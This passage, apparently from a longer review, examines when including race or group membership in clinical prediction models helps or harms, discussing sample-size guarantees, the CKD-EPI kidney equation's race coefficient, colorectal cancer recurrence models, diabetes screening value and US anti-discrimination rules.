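The results list 25,366 records for the larger intensive care dataset, but the appendix describes 21,139 patients. The difference is a fifth of the appendix figure, the same share that the researchers set aside for testing. The kidney injury cohort has the same proportional excess, with counts of 2,066 and 1,722. This may be a harmless counting error. But if the training data included the test patients, the results would overstate the performance of separate models in particular, because those fit their training data most closely.

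Some improvements involve very few people. The error rates for heart disease are all multiples of 1/76, so the test set probably had 76 people, and the 2.6-point improvement from decoupling would amount to two fewer errors.

### A guarantee that needs half a million people

How large must a group be before a gain on the training data can be trusted? Suriyakumar and colleagues answer this with their Proposition 4. If the group's gain in training is ε, then its true gain is positive with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the group's size n satisfies

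n ≥ [4D ln(2n/D + 1) + ln(8/δ)] / ε².

D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. For a linear classifier, it roughly equals the number of features. Because n appears on both sides, the smallest sufficient sample size has to be found by trial and error.

With 26 features (the number in the sleep apnea data), a 5-point gain and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 435,000 people in each group. The lemma used to prove the proposition has a slightly different logarithm and requires about 481,000. The largest of the six datasets has 25,366 records in total.

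For groups of fewer than about 350 people, the formula requires a gain of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Only one of the six sleep apnea groups, men aged 30 to 60, is larger than that.

The requirement is so high because the guarantee has to hold for every possible population and every model that training might have picked after seeing the data. A smaller group can still gain, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it. Testing on new people needs far fewer people. For two models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance, gives the same confidence in a 5-point gain with about 2,400 people per group. Few clinical datasets have that many people in their smallest groups either.

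### Estimation error in a shared model

Small samples also affect the generic model, and its errors can benefit one group at another's expense. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied this for a linear model that two groups share and that doesn't use group membership.

Their result is easiest to follow when the model predicts a single number. Let b be the best shared prediction, b_g the best prediction for group g, and b + e the prediction that training produces from limited data. The estimation error e changes the group's squared error by

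e² + 2e(b − b_g).

The second term can be positive or negative. It averages to zero over the groups because b is the prediction with the lowest average error, so the overall error rises only by e².

Suppose two groups of equal size have best predictions of 0 and 1. The best shared prediction is 0.5, which gives each group a squared error of 0.25. If training produces 0.6 instead, the error rises to 0.36 for one group and falls to 0.16 for the other, and the average rises only to 0.26. A prediction of 0.51 raises the average by just 0.0001 but changes each group's error by about 0.01. As the estimation error shrinks, its effect on the average shrinks much faster than its effect on each group.

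Fallah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a given group has close to a 50% chance of doing better with the estimated model than with the ideal shared one. The two groups can't both do better at once. Fallah and colleagues also find a similar redistribution in logistic regression.

Gains from personalization are measured against the generic model, so a group can appear to gain only because the generic model happened to predict poorly for it. With another sample from the same population, the gain might vanish or appear in a different group.

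Separate models don't shift error between groups in this way. When a model serves only one group, b equals b_g and the second term is zero, so estimation error can only make that group's predictions worse than its ideal. But the group also loses the benefit of a shared model, where additional records from either group can improve the estimate for both, as Fallah and colleagues note.

### Separate equations for heart disease risk

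American doctors have used separate models for years. The pooled cohort equations, which two American heart associations introduced in 2013, estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years, using different equations by sex and race. "Pooled" refers to the data, which came from four community studies with more than 24,000 participants, according to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, which adds that later studies found mixed accuracy in other populations.

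*Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations for Estimating Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the 2013 equations overestimated risk by an average of 20%. Cardiovascular Business, a trade publication, reports that they were also significantly overfit and gave widely varying estimates for Black patients. The revision used data on 26,689 adults from six studies. It left out a study whose participants were already adults in 1948 and added two with data from 2000 to 2012.

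Separate equations fitted to too little data would be expected to overfit and give erratic estimates for one group. The general overestimate more likely comes from old data, since heart disease risk has changed since the mid-twentieth century. Neither account compares the separate equations with a single equation fitted to the same participants, so it is unclear whether using separate equations left Black patients better or worse off.

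## The race coefficient in kidney function equations

Testing whether race made the heart disease equations better or worse for Black patients would require fitting a second equation, without race, to the same participants. The group behind the standard American equation for kidney function made this kind of comparison in 2021. That equation used to raise the estimate by 15.9% for every patient recorded as Black.

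### From a blood test to a filtration rate

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Its unit is millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, shortened here to ml. A rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Researchers can measure GFR by injecting a substance that the kidneys filter out and tracking how fast it leaves the body, but this is too slow for routine care. Laboratories instead estimate it with equations based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A high level suggests slow filtration but can also come from having more muscle, so the equations use age and sex to allow for such differences.

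The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, or CKD-EPI, published its equation in 2009. For a man whose creatinine level S is above 0.9 mg per decilitre, the estimate (eGFR) is

eGFR = 141 × (S/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black.

For women, 0.7 replaces 0.9 and the result is multiplied by 1.018. The exponents are different at lower creatinine levels. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 gets an estimate of 54, or 62 if his record lists him as Black. The same blood test therefore puts him below the cut-off for kidney disease unless his record lists him as Black.

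CKD-EPI fitted the equation by least squares to the logarithms of GFR and creatinine, using pooled data from ten studies with 8,254 participants. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so the race coefficient of 1.159 corresponds to a dummy variable with a weight of about 0.148. This gives Black patients a separate intercept but the same slopes for creatinine and age as other patients of the same sex. The equation treats sex more flexibly, with different exponents for men and women at low creatinine levels.

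The equation included the coefficient because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. When creatinine is raised to the power −1.209, multiplying the estimate by 1.159 offsets a creatinine level about 13% higher.

### Three equations on the same 4,050 people

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the 2009 equation with two ways of removing race. The first deleted the race coefficient and left the rest of the equation unchanged, as some hospitals had already done. The second refitted the equation to the same ten studies without race as an input, which slightly changed all the other numbers. The refitted version, now known as the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, gives 58 for the 60-year-old man, whatever his race.

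Researchers tested the equations on 579 Black and 3,471 non-Black participants from 12 other studies that had measured GFR directly. The table shows the median error, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value (P30), and the share that put a person in the correct stage of kidney function.

| Creatinine equation | Group | Median error (ml) | P30 | Correct stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
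| 2009, with race | Black | 3.7 too high | 85.1% | 63.2% |
| 2009, with race | non-Black | 0.5 too high | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| 2009, coefficient deleted | Black | 7.1 too low | 86.4% | 59.2% |
| 2009, coefficient deleted | non-Black | 0.5 too high | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| 2021, refitted without race | Black | 3.6 too low | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| 2021, refitted without race | non-Black | 3.9 too high | 86.5% | 66.7% |

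The refitted equation is the generic model here, so it is the baseline for rationality. Adding race raised P30 by 3.0 points for non-Black participants and lowered it by 2.1 points for Black participants, the smaller group. Weighted by group size, overall P30 still rose by 0.857 × 3.0 − 0.143 × 2.1, or about 2.3 points.

The loss is about 12 people out of 579, and the 95% intervals for Black participants' two accuracy figures (82.2 to 87.9 and 84.5 to 90.0) overlap a lot. Overlap is a crude test when both equations are applied to the same people. It would be better to count the participants for whom only one equation's estimate was within 30% of the measured value.

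The other measures don't show the same loss of accuracy. Including race raised the share of participants placed in the correct stage by 1.4 percentage points for Black participants and 1.8 for the rest. The median error for Black participants was almost the same size with or without race, but in opposite directions. So for Black patients, the 2009 equation fails the rationality condition when accuracy is measured by P30 but passes when it is measured by correct staging.

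Deleting the race coefficient gives Black patients the predictions meant for non-Black patients, so it can be used to test envy-freeness. Black participants would have scored 1.3 points higher on P30 with those predictions, so envy-freeness fails by that measure. However, their stage classification would have been 4.0 points less accurate, and their median error would have nearly doubled. Deleting the coefficient also does not produce a generic model, because the remaining weights were fitted with race included.

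Removing race by either method leaves a gap of about 7.6 ml between the groups' median errors. Deleting the coefficient puts nearly all of the error on Black patients, while refitting the equation without race splits it between the groups. Inker and colleagues also varied the weight of Black participants in the original data from 0 to 100%. This shifted each group's error but left the gap unchanged.

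### A measure that favors low estimates

Deleting the coefficient doubled the median error for Black participants but also raised their P30, the share of estimates between 0.7 and 1.3 times the true value. The way P30 is calculated probably explains this. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range from 0.7 to 1.3 is √(0.7 × 1.3), or about 0.95, so if an equation's proportional errors scatter evenly, its P30 is highest when the typical estimate is about 5% too low.

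The Black participants had an average measured GFR of 84. Relative to that average, the median error was an overestimate of about 4% with the 2009 equation, which includes race, an underestimate of about 8% with race deleted, and an underestimate of about 4% after refitting. The refitted equation is closest to the favored 5% underestimate, followed by the deleted version and then the 2009 equation. They rank in the same order on P30.

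Some of the apparent harm from the coefficient may therefore come from a mismatch between the training loss and P30. Least squares on logarithms penalizes halving the true value as much as doubling it, but P30 penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. That suits a doctor who fears missing kidney disease better than one who fears withholding a drug.

### Why 1.159 was too high in the new studies

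The 2009 equation had no systematic error for either group in the 10 original studies, but its estimates for Black participants were too high in the 12 new ones. Interpolation between the results with and without the race coefficient shows that a coefficient of about 1.11 would have given both groups the same median error. This is an example of the fifth departure from the ideal conditions, in which the population differs from the training data.

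The Black participants in the two sets of studies were very different people:

| Black participants | Original studies | New studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured GFR | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| Measured GFR below 60 | 59% | 17% |
| Women | 39% | 24% |
| Diabetes | 11% | 33% |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 47% | 29% |

Among non-Black participants, average GFR rose only slightly, from 73.2 to 75.1. A single coefficient is an average over everyone who took part, so if the right correction differs between sick and healthy people, or between heavier and lighter ones, a new mix of participants needs a new coefficient. Pooling studies can add to the problem, because when most of a group's members come from a few studies, the group's coefficient also reflects anything peculiar to those studies, such as the method of measuring GFR.

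Inker and colleagues checked whether differences in measurement could explain the errors by adjusting for them. The 2009 equation then had no systematic error for Black participants, but its estimates for non-Black participants became too low. The difference between the groups' errors stayed at 3.2 ml. Measurement may therefore explain why the estimates were too high overall, but not why the equation overestimated kidney function more for Black participants than for non-Black participants.

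The category "Black" also covers different populations in different places. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants in the CKD-EPI work were African Americans, while a European consortium, EKFC, recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. Even for African Americans, the coefficient has changed. An older equation, from a study of 1,628 patients, used 1.210, according to *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*.

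*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that, in Amsterdam's HELIUS study, the 2009 equation with its race coefficient gave adults of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin estimates 3 to 5 ml higher than those of other participants. Without the coefficient, or with the 2021 equation, their estimates were about 9 to 10 ml lower than those of other participants. Without measured GFR, there is no way to know which estimates are more accurate.

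The relation between creatinine and GFR can also change, for example with diet or muscle mass. Suppose that in some new population Black patients' creatinine is only 5% higher at the same GFR, not 13%. The right factor is then 1.05^1.209, or about 1.06. The 2009 equation's estimates for these patients would be 9% too high, and deleting the coefficient would make them 6% too low. Deletion gives the smaller error on a logarithmic scale if the right factor is below √1.159, or about 1.08. The factor in the new studies was 1.11, which is above that threshold and fits with the larger median error after deletion.

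Adding more participants like the original ones would only have made the estimate of the race coefficient, 1.159, more precise. To correct the error, developers need measured GFR from the patients the equation will be used for.

### A second blood marker

The kidneys also filter out cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues fitted an equation that uses both markers but not race. Its P30 was 90.5% for Black participants and 90.8% for the others, and it put 68.4% of Black participants and 70.2% of the others in the correct stage. All four figures are higher than those of the 2009 creatinine equation with race.

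An earlier two-marker equation that included race had a race coefficient of only 1.080. Researchers fitted it to a somewhat different set of studies, but the drop suggests that race had partly been a proxy for something that cystatin C reflects. Race also seems to have been a proxy in the lung function models, where including it helped less once the models had better body measurements.

Adding race to the two-marker equation produced the familiar split. P30 rose to 92.4% for non-Black participants and fell to 88.6% for Black participants.

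### Other patients, other errors

Later tests found errors of different sizes and even in different directions. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* collected 23 validations among Black people from six studies. Five equations overestimated the filtration rate and nine underestimated it. Creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate it. The largest underestimate, 12.3 ml, came from the 2009 equation with its race coefficient removed, although the 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 20.1.

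*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that removing the race coefficient did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people in an English cohort with moderate kidney disease. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a real loss of accuracy can easily go undetected in a small group. The study also found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate for Black than for white participants, but found no such difference for any equation that included cystatin C.

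Both equations performed poorly in the British HEROIC study of people with kidney disease caused by diabetes. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* reports a P30 of 68.9% for the 2009 equation and 72.6% for the 2021 one. The 2021 estimates were 7.6 ml too low for Black patients, about twice the error in Inker and colleagues' data, and 7.5 ml too high for South Asian patients. CKD-EPI had counted South Asians as "non-Black", a group for which the 2021 equation gives higher estimates than the 2009 one, so the switch to a race-free equation probably made the overestimate for South Asian patients larger.

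GMJ News' *New kidney function equations show promise across ethnic groups* (2026) reports that in another British cohort, AIM CKD, two newer equations were more accurate across ethnic groups, particularly for South Asians. It adds that patients' later health should be studied before the equations are widely adopted. The EKFC equation, one of the newer approaches, adjusts creatinine by a population reference value called Q. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* recommends this equation partly because it can be used wherever a Q-value is available, and mentions race-specific Q-values as an option. Using those values makes race a group attribute in the equation again, and the same two conditions apply.

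### Diagnoses and transplant waiting lists

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on race in these equations. After ten months of work, it recommended that every American laboratory immediately switch to the refitted equation, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still urging a nationwide switch for decisions about medication.

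Inker and colleagues estimated how each choice would change the number of American adults classified as having chronic kidney disease. They applied the equations to survey data from 1999 to 2002 and scaled the results to the 2019 population.

| Creatinine equation | Black adults with kidney disease | Non-Black adults with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 4.56 million (14.3%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
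| 2009, coefficient deleted | 5.65 million (17.8%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
| 2021, refitted without race | 5.18 million (16.3%) | 22.02 million (10.3%) |

Refitting the equation without race adds a diagnosis of kidney disease for roughly 620,000 Black adults and removes one for more than 3 million other adults, though public debate has mostly been about Black patients. The survey shows who falls below the diagnostic cut-off, but not how many of these changes correct an error.

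The cut-off for transplants is lower, and American adults can generally start collecting waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls to 20. With the coefficient, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the unadjusted figure had fallen to 17.3. If kidney function declines by 3 ml a year, the delay is about 11 months. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation held back Black patients' access to transplants for years.

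Dropping the race coefficient at twelve Philadelphia-area health systems moved 721 patients onto the kidney transplant waiting list or higher up it, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023.

This is strong evidence that the coefficient affected care, but it doesn't show whether the coefficient was accurate. Inker and colleagues' test data barely test whether 1.159 was right for people close to needing a transplant, because only 14 of their 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. Donor kidneys are also scarce, so when some patients move up the list, others must wait longer.

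### Was it right to remove the coefficient?

Defenders of the coefficient can point to the median errors and the stages patients are assigned. With race, Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR got estimates that differed by about 3 ml. Without it, the difference is more than 7 ml, and both groups are more often put in the wrong stage. An estimate that is too low can lead to a false diagnosis or make a doctor withhold a drug the patient could safely take. Non-Black patients face the opposite risks under the refitted equation, a missed diagnosis or a drug they should not have. Inker and colleagues describe all these risks, although two of the equations they tested were their own race-free proposals.

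The best argument against the coefficient is that race is a social classification, and a single category covers people with very different ancestry, diets and bodies. The estimate for a man with one Black and one white parent would change by 16% depending on which race someone recorded for him. The coefficient also erred by making Black patients look healthier than anyone else with the same blood test result, when they already had a disproportionate share of kidney failure. If a late referral does more harm than an early one, then underestimating GFR by 3.6 ml is better than overestimating it by 3.7.

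Much of the disagreement is therefore about which error is worse, and that depends on the decision. A low estimate helps a patient who is waiting for a kidney but may hurt one who needs a full dose of chemotherapy. The accuracy case against the coefficient is modest, since it is based on a 2-point difference in a measure that favors low estimates. The case for removal depends more on the consequences and on how crude race is as a category. Neither argument necessarily applies to other diseases, and there is evidence that leaving race out of prediction models for colorectal cancer does harm.

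The case for just deleting the coefficient is much weaker, at least in populations like the one Inker and colleagues tested. Deletion leaves Black patients with the largest errors and the lowest share in the correct stage, and it doesn't help non-Black patients. The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports using the 2009 equation without its value for Black people, because they make up a smaller share of the population in Europe. This keeps the estimates accurate for the majority, which the refitted equation would not. The federation also recommends wider use of cystatin C, which looks like the best option for American patients too. The two-marker equation without race did better for both groups than the old creatinine equation with race, so the main objection is the cost and availability of a second test.

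### What American rules require

Hospitals have largely acted on their own. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more institutions and medical fields are giving up tools that use race. Federal law restricts such tools but does not ban race as an input.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), organizations must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The 2021 kidney equation also falls under the rule because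 it uses age and sex. The requirements took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* says the rule is not meant to hinder the use of such tools.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation. HHS (2026) explained in a June notice that the ruling concerned the regulation's expanded definition of sex discrimination, which is separate from its duties on decision tools.

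Then in July 2026, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This liability had covered practices that harm a racial group without intent to discriminate. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. It amends the Title VI regulations and leaves the text on decision tools unchanged. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the change could make it harder to challenge a tool that doesn't use race but happens to work badly for one group. An explicit race coefficient is a different case because it treats patients differently by race.

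The duties to identify tools and reduce risk don't specify a test of accuracy. A hospital could list every tool that uses race, replace some of them, and never compare the prediction errors for any group before and after the change.

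## Colorectal cancer models that lose accuracy without race

Removing race from a model without comparing its errors across groups can also do harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how obstetrics and nephrology moved quickly to remove race from their algorithms by 2021. Others warned that dropping a strong predictor could widen health disparities. Two American studies of colorectal cancer tested how leaving race out of a model affects its predictions for each group.

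### Predicting which cancers will return

After colorectal cancer surgery, doctors can use a patient's risk of recurrence to decide how closely to follow them. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues modelled that risk for 4,230 patients who had surgery at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the cancer returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 9.5% of White patients and 12.5% of a combined group of Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients ("Asian" below).

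The researchers compared four models:

- one without race and ethnicity
- one with race and ethnicity, plus interactions between race and the stage of the cancer
- one with interactions between race and every other predictor
- a separate model for each group

They used five-fold cross-validation, so every prediction came from a model trained on other patients.

Omitting race hurt calibration most for Black patients. A calibration slope of 1 means actual risk rises at the same rate as predicted risk. For Black patients, the slope was 1.51 without race, so the model overestimated risk for those at low risk and underestimated it for those at high risk. When the model included race and its interaction with stage, the slope was 1.09.

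The error rates are weaker evidence for including race. Khor and colleagues counted a predicted risk above 5% as high. In the table, "missed" is the share of recurrences rated low-risk, and "false alarms" is the share of patients without a recurrence rated high-risk. Net benefit combines the two into a score with a maximum of 100. Because the cut-off is 5%, it counts one missed recurrence as heavily as 19 false alarms. "With race" means the model that includes race and its interaction with stage.

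| Group | Patients | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,249 | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 62.7 | 60.4 |
| Black | 554 | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 72.5 | 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 937 | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| Asian | 490 | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 65.7 | 67.5 |
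| Everyone | 4,230 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% | 65.4 | 64.6 |

The model without race missed a larger share of recurrences in all three minority groups than the model with race. For Black patients, though, the difference was about one recurrence out of 76, and the model with race raised about 47 more false alarms. For Asian patients, the model with race caught about five more recurrences out of 61 and raised about 75 more false alarms.

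Leaving race out lowered net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients, raised it for White and Black patients, and raised it slightly overall. Adding race would therefore violate rationality for White and Black patients. These differences are small, and Khor and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. For Hispanic patients, every model had a lower net benefit than following everyone closely, which scored 67.5.

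Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. They measured unfairness by the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, which can shrink because the model gets worse for the best-served group. The gap in AUC narrowed from 0.073 to 0.047, mainly because the AUC for Black patients, the highest of any group, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. No group's AUC rose. The gap in false alarms grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points.

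The study can't show whether interactions improve on a simple race term, because every model that includes race also includes an interaction. Adding interactions beyond the one with stage made predictions worse. When race interacted with every predictor, AUC was lower for all four groups than in the model without race, and it fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients. The calibration slope for Asian patients was 0.58, which means their predictions were too extreme. Separate models for each group did about as badly. Both designs estimated the weights for Asian patients from about 50 recurrences in each round of training, and Khor and colleagues also suspect that their groups were too small.

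### When family history is recorded less reliably

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives a reason to include race that doesn't depend on biological differences. A doctor may not ask about illnesses among a patient's relatives, or the patient may not know about them. If this happens more often in one group, a record of "no family history" is less reassuring for that group.

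Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In both groups, half the people have a relative who had the cancer. These people have a 30% risk of getting it, and everyone else has a 10% risk. The records for A are complete, but the records for B wrongly list half of the people with an affected relative as having none. The last three columns show the risks least squares would estimate.

| Group | Recorded family history | People | Actual risk | Without group | With a group term | With group and interaction |
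|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 500 | 30% | 30% | 28.6% | 30% |
| A | no | 500 | 10% | 14% | 11.4% | 10% |
| B | yes | 250 | 30% | 30% | 32.9% | 30% |
| B | no | 750 | 16.7% | 14% | 15.7% | 16.7% |

Of the 750 people in B with no recorded family history, 250 actually have one, which raises the average risk in this category to 16.7%. A model without group membership estimates a 14% risk for everyone with no recorded history, which is too low for B and too high for A. Adding a group term brings both estimates closer to the truth, but it also shifts the estimates for people with a recorded history, which were already right. The model needs an interaction between group and recorded history to get all four estimates right. Group membership helps here even though the groups have the same risk and the same family histories.

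Zink and colleagues looked for this pattern among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants (2% lower odds, with a 95% interval from 28% lower to 29% higher).

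Researchers compared a model without race to one that added race and an interaction between race and family history. The model without race used one weight for family history, so having a family history raised the predicted odds by 26% for both Black and White participants. In the model with race, it raised the odds by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. Among participants who reported no family history, the model with race gave Black participants 38% higher odds than White participants.

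Adding race improved calibration for both groups, because the model without race had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. AUC rose only slightly, from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants. Adding race had a larger effect on who counted as high-risk. Black participants' share of the half with higher predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

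But underreporting alone can't explain such a large difference in the predictive value of family history. If an affected relative raises the odds by 80% in both groups, and every Black participant who answered "don't know" had an affected relative, they would still make up only about 8% of those without a reported history. A reported history would then raise the odds by about 70%. For the figure to be close to zero, many of the "yes" answers would have to be wrong too, or family history would have to indicate something different about risk for Black participants, perhaps because of differences in screening.

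The pattern remained when Zink and colleagues tried other ways of coding the answers and added education, income and insurance to the model. So the study gives good evidence that recorded family history should get less weight for Black participants, but weaker evidence about why. The correction improves predictions whatever the cause, as long as new patients' records have the same problem.

Race only roughly indicates the quality of a patient's record. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* notes that family-history items can also disadvantage recent immigrants, whom a race variable would not identify.

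### The general case for including race

Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that doctors should use every easily observed fact that helps to predict illness, including race. A doctor who knows how risk varies with race as well as the usual facts can choose the best care for each combination, while a doctor who knows only how it varies with the usual facts must treat everyone who shares those facts alike. Patients are no better off under the second approach, and they are worse off if the best care differs by race. Manski concludes that leaving race out "would harm patients of all races".

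Manski's argument applies the proof for an ideal model to choosing a treatment instead of making a prediction. It also assumes accurate estimates, which a race term doesn't provide if it is based on too few patients or on patients unlike the new ones. Manski's conclusion goes further than the argument supports, because a group whose treatment stays the same loses nothing when race is left out.

### What a better estimate is worth

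A more accurate risk estimate helps a patient only if it changes a decision. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens, using survey data on about 18,000 American adults. A model based on age and body mass index was badly calibrated by race. About 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes.

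The researchers assumed that detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of screening one person. Someone with risk r therefore gains 70r − 1 from screening, measured in screening costs, so screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.4%. If the model estimates an Asian patient's risk at 1% when it is really 2%, the patient misses a screening worth 70 × 0.02 − 1, or 0.4 screening costs. At $100 per screening, that is $40. A patient with a 10% risk would lose $600 by missing screening, but an estimate off by a factor of two would still be above the 1.4% threshold.

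Most people weren't close enough to the cut-off for race to change their recommendation. The recommendation was the same with and without race in the model for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black participants. Including race was worth about $1.50 per person on average, ranging from nearly $8 for Asian participants to less than $2 for White participants and about 5 cents for Hispanic and Black participants.

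*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) repeats the analysis for three other diseases, starting from established models that include race. The benefits in the table are per 10,000 people, and one unit is the value of intervening for one person who has the disease or would develop it.

| Disease | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit without race | Gain from adding race |
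|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases. But the researchers assumed that the models with race were correct and made the versions without race by averaging over the racial groups, so their method could not have shown any harm from adding race. Khor and colleagues instead compared the predictions of two fitted models with actual recurrences, and found that adding race lowered the overall net benefit.

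Including race in a model matters more when treatment is scarce. Doctors normally recommend a statin above a cardiovascular risk of 7.5%, where the benefits and drawbacks balance, so a patient near that cut-off loses little from a wrong decision. If there were enough statins only for the riskiest quarter of people, the cut-off would rise to 12%, and patients just below it would miss out on a worthwhile treatment. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would then increase the benefit to Black patients by about 80 units per 10,000 people, from 533 without it. Kidney transplants are similarly scarce, but diabetes screening usually isn't.

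Changing a model's predictors can also change many decisions with little effect on the overall benefit. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter from a young child with a fever. Its developers had replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier urinary infection. The recommendation changed for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from "no" to "yes", and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly from "yes" to "no". The expected benefit, on a scale based on medical costs, was 0.950 for both versions.

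### Objections and replies

Many critics object that race stands in for social causes. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that algorithms have used race as a proxy for biological differences, which has led to unjust and harmful treatment. They want models to use social and environmental factors instead. Manski replies that a predictor only has to be associated with the outcome. A relative's breast cancer helps to predict a woman's own risk, whether through shared genes or a shared environment.

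Manski's reply is sound for prediction, but better predictors can make race unnecessary, as they apparently did in UTICalc. In the diabetes study, however, the errors by race persisted after the researchers added income, insurance, access to food, family history and several body measurements.

Racial and ethnic classification also varies between research studies, official statistics and clinics, and over time, as *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes. The colorectal cancer studies classified race in different ways. Zink and colleagues counted anyone who marked "Black" on a survey as Black, but counted people as White only if they marked "White" and nothing else. Khor and colleagues took race from membership records, preferred language and birth certificates. Manski argues that race is worth including however it is classified, provided it has predictive power.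 But a clinic that classifies patients differently from the original study may lose some of that power, so it needs to test the model on its own records.

Another worry is that using race encourages people to see racial differences as biological, or makes patients trust doctors less. When Manski wrote, apparently no one had studied how many Americans object. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) have since surveyed 1,750 adults in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*. About 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. Among Black respondents, 29% wanted race left out, as did 30% of Hispanic respondents, 17% of Asian respondents and 17% of White respondents.

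The survey also suggests that the proposed substitutes for race could be less popular than race itself. For a hypothetical cancer model, 39% of respondents were uncomfortable with using income and 22% with using zip code, but only 9% with using race. About 8% were uncomfortable if the doctor discussed how and why race was used, compared with 31% if the doctor used it without asking. Only 9% remembered a doctor ever telling them that race had played a part in a decision.

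Critics also fear that race adjustments direct care away from minority patients. The kidney coefficient did this, but in both colorectal cancer studies, including race put more Black patients in the high-risk category. Because the effect depends on the disease, it can't support a general rule for or against including race. If the gain is worth only a few cents per patient, even a small loss of trust would be a good reason to leave race out. Decisions about scarce treatments need more caution, because a wrong ranking does patients more harm.

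### When including race is likely to help

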